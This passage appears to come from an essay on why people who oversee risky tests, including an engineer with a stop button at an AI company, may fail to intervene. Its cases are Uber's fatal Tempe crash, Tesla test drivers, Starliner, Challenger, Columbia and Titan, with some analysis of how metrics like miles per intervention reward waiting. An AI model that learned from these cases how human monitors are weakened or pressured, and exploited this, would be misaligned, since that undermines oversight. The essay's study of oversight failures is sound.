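Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort that the person would pay 1 penny to avoid. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time, because the extra accuracy would earn them less than 1 penny on average. They would be knowingly accepting a higher risk of error.

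The researchers tested three payment schemes on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for solving the picture themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving pictures on which the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only when the AI is unsure |
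|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where humans usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Paying for independent effort made people rely on the AI much less, but it barely changed their overall accuracy. The targeted bonus helped most on the pictures where human judgement was most valuable. The bonus on every picture partly backfired, because people often chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI's answer. Some said they did this to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI.

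Holstein and colleagues show that modest payments can quickly change how often people defer to an AI system. But they didn't give anyone a stake in the AI being right or in the task continuing, and they didn't ask people how likely the AI was to be wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a stake would change how an overseer judges the evidence.

### Weak effects and people who resisted

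Researchers have had trouble producing the bias reliably, even among forensic experts. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany judged whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each learned from letters and phone notes that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The court group provided the neutral comparison that Murrie and colleagues didn't have.

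On a 100-point scale of credibility, the defence group averaged about 20, the victim's side about 27 and the court group about 28. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.06). People's side slightly affected which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all of that evidence favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the victim), the defence group scored 0.19 lower than the victim's side, a difference that only just reached significance.

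The study was smaller than planned because many volunteers did not know enough about credibility assessment, so it could have missed a modest effect. Under German rules, experts must also rule out every alternative explanation before they call a statement credible, which may have lowered the ratings in all three groups. The letters focused on different evidence, so the small shift may have come from what people had just read rather than from loyalty to a client.

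Half the participants compared rival explanations using a method developed by intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table and marked whether it fitted each explanation, but this made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they emphasised. The defence group found the case 13 points easier to judge than the court group did, on a 100-point scale. The defence group had read a one-sided letter and may have felt less of the doubt that would have made them re-examine the evidence.

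Earlier attempts also gave mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert describe one team that produced the bias with letters from the two sides, and another that couldn't produce it with the same materials. They also cite a study in which the bias appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. That condition would apply to the engineer, since the strange address could plausibly be harmless, but much less to someone watching a model publish malicious software.

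Some professionals remain unbiased even when the evidence is unclear. *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that not every expert in the original American experiment gave biased scores. RSOL Wisconsin reports that the researchers searched their data for differences between the experts who were swayed and those who weren't, but found none. A company therefore can't yet use these results to identify engineers who would remain unbiased.

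Awareness of bias may sometimes help people resist it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches their stereotypes. They found no such pattern among 1,345 civil servants. The test came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. However, they had no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard about it, and they studied prejudice rather than personal gain. Still, months of news about ruined families may make people more alert to bias than reading a paragraph about it does.

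## What happened when test drivers were the safeguard for self-driving cars?

Most of the people in those experiments could do no harm by being wrong, but a fallback operator's mistakes in a self-driving car can kill. Companies that test these cars on public roads rely on the operator to sit in the car, watch the software drive and take over if it goes wrong.

This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

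### The last six seconds

Uber required its operators to watch the road and the software, to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to log unusual events on a tablet. They had to take over in an emergency, but Uber expected them to do so only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something.

The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

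| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
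| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out where she was going. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. The company was relying on operators to handle a situation it knew the software wasn't designed for.

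The NTSB estimated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### How Uber came to depend on one person

When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second before braking while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but no alert told them to. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

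The delay may have mattered less than the limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's data, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking at once within those limits. Uber had set a high threshold for hard braking and left the operator to catch the dangers that the software missed.

The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham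 Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply. Uber fixed the interference before it resumed testing nine months later, partly by changing the frequency of its own radars.

Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made logging easier and the change let it run more cars. Some employees told managers that a lone operator might find it harder to stay alert, according to a New York Times report that Matousek summarises in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*. Uber replied that the second employee's role had been to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. The NTSB concluded that the second person had still improved safety by providing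 another pair of eyes and reminding the driver of their duties.

### The driver was distracted, but the company had the stake

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the operator kept her hands off the wheel because she wanted the test to succeed. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, but it was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not miles driven without a takeover. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Like automation bias, it can occur without a conflict of interest. She wasn't looking at the road, so she lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

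Uber was the one with a stake in continued testing, since it wanted more test miles and had to show progress. It also decided how many people sat in each car, which backup systems stayed on and how closely anyone supervised the operators. It had no safety division. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging whether the cars should be on the road.

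Uber also supervised its operators poorly. It had cameras facing them but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

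This supports the claim that Uber designed the operator's role badly, but the NTSB did not find that commercial pressure was the reason. Inexperience could explain much of the bad design. The evidence for pressure comes mainly from employees who spoke to journalists.

### Smooth rides and a demonstration for the chief executive

In 2018, Business Insider saw internal emails and interviewed seven current and former employees who had worked in the unit at the time of the crash. The employees said the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, might cancel the project. The leaders planned to impress him with a demonstration ride in about April 2018. Directors were earning around $1 million a year, so they had a lot to lose if he cancelled the project.

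In November 2017, a member of the product team sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could startle other drivers and the operator would already have taken over in a real emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

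Uber had been counting the miles between "bad experiences", which included harsh braking, since at least 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. A score like this drops immediately whenever a false alarm makes the car brake harshly, but suppressing the brakes does no harm until someone is in the road.

The timing of the emails suggests that the target caused the change, but doesn't prove it. If the software often braked unnecessarily, the engineers had a legitimate safety reason to limit its braking. They may also have accepted that reason more easily because it led to a smoother ride, which would fit Kunda's description of motivated reasoning. Some employees believed that leaders were trying to make the car look more advanced than it was, while others blamed poor communication between teams.

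Uber told Business Insider that it had reviewed its safety procedures and made many changes. A former engineer had blamed bad behaviour on bonuses for reaching milestones. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had ended them. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* describes a staff meeting at which Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, dismissed the earlier article as sensational. Khosrowshahi said it wasn't a true reflection of the unit, but admitted that "we did screw up".

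### The manager's warning

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, warned Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He wrote that the usual cause was poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) adds that Miller reported damage to a car nearly every other day in February and said Uber rarely dismissed operators for repeated infractions.

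Uber's records give a milder picture of the accidents. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in another, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the other two, pedestrians vandalised stopped cars. Miller may have been counting minor damage, or accidents while a person was driving. The 37 also leave out near misses. Miller described one in Pittsburgh, where a car swerved onto a sidewalk and managers "essentially ignored" the incident for days.

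Miller proposed shrinking the fleet, putting more than one backup driver in each car, and letting lower-level employees shut down testing if they saw a safety problem, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. An operator could already take control of one car by touching the brake, but the last proposal would have let ordinary staff stop the whole programme.

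Miller left Uber three days after sending the email, which executives reportedly ignored. Uber responded to the story with a general statement that its team was focused on returning to the road safely. Corbett reports that Uber also said an internal safety review had covered the information in the email.

After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. Any employee could report a concern and request a suspension of testing, but someone else still had to grant the request, which fell short of what Miller had asked for.

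### Drivers who watch closely but wait

In 2024, drivers on Project Rodeo, which tests Tesla's driving software on public roads, told Business Insider that the company had trained them to intervene as late as possible. By their account, they were paying attention and holding back on purpose, a problem that better driver-monitoring cameras wouldn't solve.

Test drivers have an engineering reason to wait a little longer before braking, because waiting shows what the software does. Suppose a car approaches a red light without slowing down. If the driver brakes 100 metres away, engineers can't tell whether the software would have braked at 80 metres, and they may spend weeks on a fault that doesn't exist.

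The safety objection to waiting is that it uses up the time the driver needs to correct a mistake. At 44 mph, a car travels about 65 feet a second. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator in the Tempe crash could have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. An operator who deliberately waited two seconds would have used up all of that time. Pedestrians and other drivers haven't agreed to take this risk for better data.

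Engineers can recover some of the lost information by replaying the scene in a simulator. Uber did this for the Tempe crash with later software and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. When a driver takes over early, the same method can estimate what the software would have done. But this requires a good simulator, and one Uber employee told Business Insider that the company's simulation before the crash was "almost nonexistent".

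In the threshold formula, lost data adds to C, the loss from stopping a sound test, and even a neutral overseer could give it some weight. But Tesla had set the threshold for the Rodeo drivers, so they weren't weighing the lost data themselves. Tesla would get the data, while people outside the company shared the danger. The drivers at least had their own reason to brake early, since they were in the car. The engineer at the AI company has no such reason to press the stop button.

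Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) describes safety drivers who train to take over as soon as they feel at all uncomfortable, rather than intervening late. This leads to more unnecessary takeovers, which make the software look worse on the industry's best-known measure.

### Why counting interventions rewards waiting

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their *disengagements*, the occasions when the operator takes over or the system hands back control. Companies and journalists often turn these reports into a score:

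miles per intervention = miles driven / number of interventions

A car that drives 10,000 miles with 10 interventions scores 1,000 miles per intervention. If the operator doesn't intervene in five of those doubtful moments and nothing happens, the score doubles to 2,000, even though the software is no better and the people nearby have faced more risk.

The scores attract attention because they seem to rank the companies. Matousek notes that before the crash, Uber was reportedly struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention, while Waymo, Google's sister company, reported more than 5,500 in California. Waymo (2019) then announced that it had nearly doubled its figure in 2018, across 1.2 million miles of driving. That is only about 110 disengagements, so each one avoided would have improved the score by nearly 1%. Waymo also said that it looked at a wider range of data than disengagements.

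Miller later argued that the measure gives safety drivers a reason not to take over in unsafe situations (Posky, 2019, *Uber Whistleblower*). By then Miller worked for another company developing driver-assistance systems, and so had a reason to criticise competitors. But Uber also acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress before the crash had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. Neither Miller nor Uber gave figures for how often operators held back, and the Tempe operator's reward didn't depend on the count.

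A company can also improve its score without changing what its operators do. It can define a disengagement narrowly, or let the software keep driving in situations where a more cautious system would hand over control. The NTSB pointed out that a cautious developer could therefore report more disengagements than a reckless one. *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, a forum post, quotes Uber's statement to Time magazine that the same software could get very different scores depending on where it was tested.

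A fairer score would also include the times when an operator should have stepped in and didn't. To find them, someone has to review the recordings, ideally someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result. Uber had the recordings but seldom reviewed them.

### Robotaxi monitors and remote operators

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Nearly 60 hours after the launch, a monitor had to step in, which Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor* called the first true intervention. In July, a Business Insider journalist took five rides and reported several mistakes, including a car driving the wrong way on a one-way street. Safety monitors or remote agents had to intervene, and nobody was hurt, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving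 Errors* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

These monitors do step in, but they work for Tesla, which wants to show that its cars can drive themselves. An intervention in front of a paying passenger or a journalist is bad publicity, so a monitor could feel pressure not to intervene even if Tesla never mentioned it.

Remote operators who look at a car only when its software asks for help can't correct a mistake that the software hasn't recognised. In Tempe, the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been far too late to call a remote operator. When the NTSB reviewed California's rules in 2019, the state required continuous remote monitoring for tests with nobody in the car. The protection this gives depends on how many cars each person watches and whether they can stop one without asking a supervisor.

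Outsiders can't judge either arrangement without knowing how often people intervene and why. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. But if someone intervenes in time to prevent a crash, the order doesn't require the company to report it. The public learned about the mistakes in Austin because a journalist happened to be in the car.

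In December 2019, the NTSB wrote to the regulator asking it to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing and to check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require an application from each developer and have a group of experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The regulator's 2021 order requires much less, because companies have to report only after something has gone wrong.

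The NTSB also asked Uber to finish building its safety management system, which Uber expected to take until 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

None of these recommendations would have changed who employs the operator or what the employer rewards. Arizona's proposed expert group would have come closest to making oversight independent of the company, because people outside the company would have had to approve the company's plan before testing began.

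## Who should judge whether a spacecraft or submersible is safe to test?

Boeing couldn't fly astronauts in its Starliner capsule until NASA agreed that it was safe enough, a kind of outside approval that Uber's cars lacked. But NASA was also the customer and wanted the capsule in service.

After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, the US could no longer send astronauts to the International Space Station on its own. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for two new spacecraft, worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It wanted two so that astronauts could still fly if one was late or had a fault, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner fell years behind, and the company had to pay most of the extra costs, which passed $2 billion in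 2025.

NASA and Boeing both had a stake in Starliner's first crewed test flight, in June 2024. It was the last step before NASA could approve the capsule for regular trips, and another delay would have cost Boeing money and left NASA dependent on SpaceX. On 19 February 2026, NASA released a report on its investigation of the flight. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said NASA had let the goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions.

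### Five failed thrusters

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in the Starliner capsule on 5 June for a stay of 8 to 14 days at the space station. As they approached the station, five of the small thrusters that steer the capsule failed. Starliner could no longer move forward and had only partial control over which way it pointed, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Wilmore flew by hand while controllers test-fired the failed thrusters. They recovered four, and the capsule docked.

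The investigators praised the decision to keep going. Backing away for another attempt, or heading straight back to Earth, could have made the thruster failures worse. The engineer at the AI company can always make the test safer by pressing the stop button, but stopping can put a crew in orbit in more danger, so the safest time to stop a crewed flight is before launch.

The thrusters probably failed because they overheated. New Space Economy explains that sunlight, repeated firing and the larger engines nearby warmed them until some of the oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, turned to vapour. Less of it reached the combustion chamber. Heat also made a Teflon seal bulge into the flow and partly block it. The capsule's software detected the falling pressure and switched the thrusters off. NASA was still investigating the technical root cause when it released the report.

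### The warnings before launch

Engineers had reason to worry about the thrusters before the first Starliner ever flew. Tests before 2019 showed that they might get hotter than the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them, meaning the conditions in which it had shown that they worked. Then came three uncrewed attempts, which NASASpaceflight (2026) describes:

| Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|
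| December 2019 | A clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters too much. Ten failed, and it never reached the station |
| August 2021 | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut before launch |
| May 2022 | Three thrusters failed, but the capsule reached the station |

In a letter to NASA's staff, Isaacman wrote that the investigations of the two uncrewed flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as unexplained. Some of this could happen without a conflict of interest. The capsule recorded pressure in the thrusters much less often than it fired them, so engineers had patchy data and mistook some failures for faulty sensors, according to New Space Economy. Ground crews also cooled the thrusters between test runs to save time, so the thrusters didn't get as hot as they would in space.

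But NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without settling the question of heat. The investigators concluded that this decision mischaracterised how severe the risk was. They didn't establish whether the people who made it believed the thrusters would cope or knew the risk was larger than they admitted. Two flights had returned safely despite thruster failures, which could have reassured someone who wanted to launch.

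NASA also relaxed its own safety requirements. A crewed capsule should be able to leave orbit even after two separate failures. Shortly before the flight, reviewers discovered that Starliner could tolerate only one, and the programme accepted the exception. NASA's *ASAP 2024 Annual Report* (2025) raises a similar problem with the thrusters that steer the crew's section during re-entry. NASA waived the backup requirement for these thrusters, apparently without the test data to justify it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP), which Congress set up in 1968 after three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire, couldn't work out how NASA had made that decision.

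### What the wish for a second spacecraft did

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Witnesses routinely described a belief that managers in the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for both Starliner and Dragon, could succeed only if Starliner launched. The people who had to decide whether the capsule was ready therefore had a career stake in the launch.

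The programme's official launch date was also less than six months away during 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight. The date kept slipping, and the investigators linked more than thirty scheduled launch attempts to schedule pressure and "decision fatigue". An engineer who wanted a year to requalify the thrusters would usually have been asking to postpone a launch that was officially months away. If the managers had admitted earlier that the capsule was years from ready, the same request would have seemed much smaller.

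It's harder to say how much the stake mattered. The culture that favoured having two providers was only one of three root causes the investigators named. The others were Boeing's inadequate engineering and NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left NASA without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. A neutral NASA could have made some of the same mistakes with so little information. The evidence for pressure also comes mostly from interviews after the flight, when everyone knew the thrusters had failed.

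Wanting a second spacecraft was also a reasonable safety goal. Without one, a fault in Dragon would have left NASA with no American alternative. This makes the agency's position partly a conflict of obligation, like the hiring manager's. But the managers had a personal stake too, because their careers depended on the launch.

Isaacman had flown on SpaceX's Dragon in 2021 and 2024, so someone at Boeing could fairly wonder whether he was a neutral judge of its capsule. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office, and he blamed NASA as well as Boeing.

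### How the capsule came home empty

With Starliner docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should ride home in it. Engineers spent about two months testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. According to Gizmodo's *Safety panel calls NASA out for downplaying the Boeing Starliner mess*, NASA and Boeing officials repeatedly told the press that the astronauts could leave in Starliner.

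Some people in the meetings felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling. Nobody published an agenda, so people went to every meeting in case the decision about how the crew would return was made there. Staff outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures*.

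The safety panel had given a much more favourable account a year earlier. The panel wrote in its 2024 report that NASA presumed the return was risky and demanded proof that it was safe, and that the agency's independent technical experts had an appropriate voice. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same process, because the panel had observed formal reviews while the investigators heard about the daily arguments behind them. The panel also admitted that it had wondered early on whether NASA would fully consider bringing the crew home another way. By December 2025 its members were more critical. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, many staff had believed the sole objective was to find a way to return the crew on Starliner.

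NASA couldn't quantify the chance that more thrusters would fail, and it kept the astronauts on the station. Starliner landed in New Mexico in September 2024 with nobody aboard. On the way down, a thruster in the crew's section failed. If the one remaining backup for that direction had failed too, anyone inside would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025.

NASA accepted the thruster risk in June but refused it by September, partly because it had learned more about the thrusters and partly because it would now lose much less by stopping. Before launch, stopping would have meant yet another delay and no test at all. By the time Starliner docked, it had met the test objectives that needed a crew on board, so NASA could send it home empty and still call much of the test a success. The station had room for the two astronauts, and a Dragon could collect them. In the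 threshold formula, this lowers C, the loss from stopping a sound test, and so lowers the threshold.

NASA's wish for a second spacecraft that could carry astronauts encouraged it to launch Starliner, but already having SpaceX's Crew Dragon made it easier to decide against bringing the crew home on Starliner.

### A mishap that nobody declared

NASA calls its most serious accidents *Type A mishaps*. These include accidents that involve at least $2 million in damage, the loss of a crewed spacecraft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner lost control on its way to the station, and Isaacman said the costs were a hundred times the threshold, which would be about $200 million. Yet NASA didn't declare a mishap until February 2026, 20 months after the flight.

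According to Isaacman's letter, concern for the programme's reputation influenced the original choice not to declare a mishap. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Instead, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself, and NASA appointed an independent team only in February 2025. Without a declaration, Boeing ran a management meeting that assessed the data, a NASA board then asked for more analysis, and the safety panel found it unclear who had the authority to decide. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the panel, said an early declaration would have dramatically improved communication about who had that authority.

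A strict reading of the definition leaves little doubt that Starliner deserved the label, but the people who would suffer from the label had too much say over whether to use it. There is a case for some reluctance, because nobody was hurt on Starliner and the label put it in the same category as two shuttle disasters that killed 14 people. However, that category also includes a research plane that recently landed in Houston with its wheels up. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel proposed a rule requiring NASA to declare a mishap or close call promptly after any anomaly that affects the safety of the crew or spacecraft.

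### Challenger, Columbia and the burden of proof

NASA's engineers had faced earlier demands to prove that something was dangerous. On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. They recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. Temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing that night.

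NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves. One told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation against their engineers' views. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove that it wasn't. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

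Moving the burden of proof can change a decision even if everyone agrees on the evidence and on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of disaster, and the data are so thin that the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Nobody can prove that the chance is above or below 1%, so the launch stops if its supporters must prove it is safe enough, and goes ahead if its opponents must prove it isn't. A manager with a stake in launching can therefore get the launch to go ahead by asking the objectors for proof, without disputing any of the data.

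In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Managers didn't pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent *technical authority* that would set technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

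NASA adopted a version of this, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. They existed throughout the Starliner programme, and the safety panel says they had an appropriate voice in the decision about the crew's return. This leaves open why they didn't prevent the earlier decisions.

The best-supported explanation is that the overseers didn't know enough. NASA owned the shuttle, but Boeing owned Starliner, and NASA was buying rides in it under a contract that limited how closely NASA's engineers followed the design. To judge whether to refuse a waiver, an official has to know that the ground tests kept the thrusters too cool. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reform gave overseers causal power, but the contract reduced their epistemic access.

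The Columbia board also designed the authority to withstand pressure from a programme. It moved the funding to headquarters because programme managers had deadlines to meet. With Starliner, headquarters itself wanted two providers. Isaacman said leadership failures reached "right up to the administrator of NASA", then Bill Nelson. Separate funding can protect an engineer from the head of one programme, but it can't make the agency neutral about its own goals.

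Dividing responsibility with Boeing made both problems worse. Before the flight, the safety panel had asked whether decisions about risk might shift to contractors, whose interests may differ from NASA's. Senior NASA staff assured the panel that everyone understood their roles, but the arguments that summer showed that they didn't.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that by June 2026 NASA had clarified who decides what during a mission, and that NASA and Boeing had both changed some of their leaders. Isaacman also wants to rebuild technical expertise among NASA's own staff. These changes should improve NASA's knowledge and authority more than they reduce its stake in going ahead, because it still wants Starliner. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that NASA plans an uncrewed flight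 in January 2027. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) explains that astronauts must wait until 2028 because the safety redesigns will take months, if not years.

### The man who was pilot, chief executive and judge

NASA at least had people whose job was to disagree, while OceanGate, an American company that took passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, had almost nobody left who could. Stockton Rush, its founder and chief executive, designed and piloted its submersible, Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded in the North Atlantic, killing Rush and the four people with him.

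The US Coast Guard's investigation of the Titan disaster found that Rush had received repeated warnings about the vessel (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). Jason Neubauer, who led the investigation, told the BBC that Rush had also served as safety officer and, by the end, as lead engineer. Neubauer called this "a consolidation of power that leads to no checks and balances" (BBC, *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*).

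Titan had a system that monitored its hull for signs of failure, but Rush set all its alert thresholds himself and was completely opposed to an audible alarm, according to The Jerusalem Post. He controlled both the decision to dive and the evidence that might have changed it. An outside inspector could have questioned, among other things, the viewport. It was rated for depths of 2,130 feet, while the Titanic lies at about 12,500, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*.

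Rush's own life depended on Titan's safety, which gave him a strong reason to be careful. Sharing the danger removes one distortion in the threshold formula, the discount on harm to strangers, but it doesn't correct a mistaken estimate of the risk. Someone who sincerely thinks an implosion very unlikely will dive however much they value their life, so their willingness to dive doesn't show that they checked the vessel properly. Rush's willingness suggests that he thought Titan would survive, though some people knowingly take large risks with their own lives. He was also a likely candidate for escalation of commitment, because he had designed the vessel and defended it for years.

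Rush's lead engineer, Tony Nissen, testified that he had refused to pilot Titan several years earlier and had told Rush, "I'm not getting in it" (The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*). His refusal didn't stop Rush from taking the submersible down with other people inside.

Giving the safety job to somebody else at OceanGate probably wouldn't have been enough either, because Rush could have fired that person. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, testified that the company fired him after he raised concerns, and the Coast Guard documented other employees whom the company dismissed or threatened for questioning safety. The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to the four other deaths, and said they would have recommended referring him to prosecutors if he had survived. They made 17 recommendations aimed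 at strengthening oversight, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

### The officer who can destroy the rocket

At American rocket ranges, the range safety officer, who can end a flight, works for the range and not for the people who want the flight to succeed. At Cape Canaveral, the range is part of the US Space Force. If a rocket goes off course, the officer can send a command that destroys it or shuts down its engines before it threatens people on the ground. When Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

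The officer doesn't have to weigh the rocket's value against the danger, because analysts do most of that beforehand. They calculate where debris could fall, draw limits that the rocket mustn't cross, and decide whether the launch can go ahead. For commercial launches, the Federal Aviation Administration limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. If a rocket has a 1% chance of failing over a certain area, and its debris would injure 0.005 people there on average, that area contributes 0.00005, or half the limit.

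Setting the limits early serves much the same purpose as stopping rules in medicine. A team that has spent years on a rocket will find it easier to agree to a line on a map a month before launch than while the rocket is drifting towards it. But the officer may then destroy a rocket that would have recovered.

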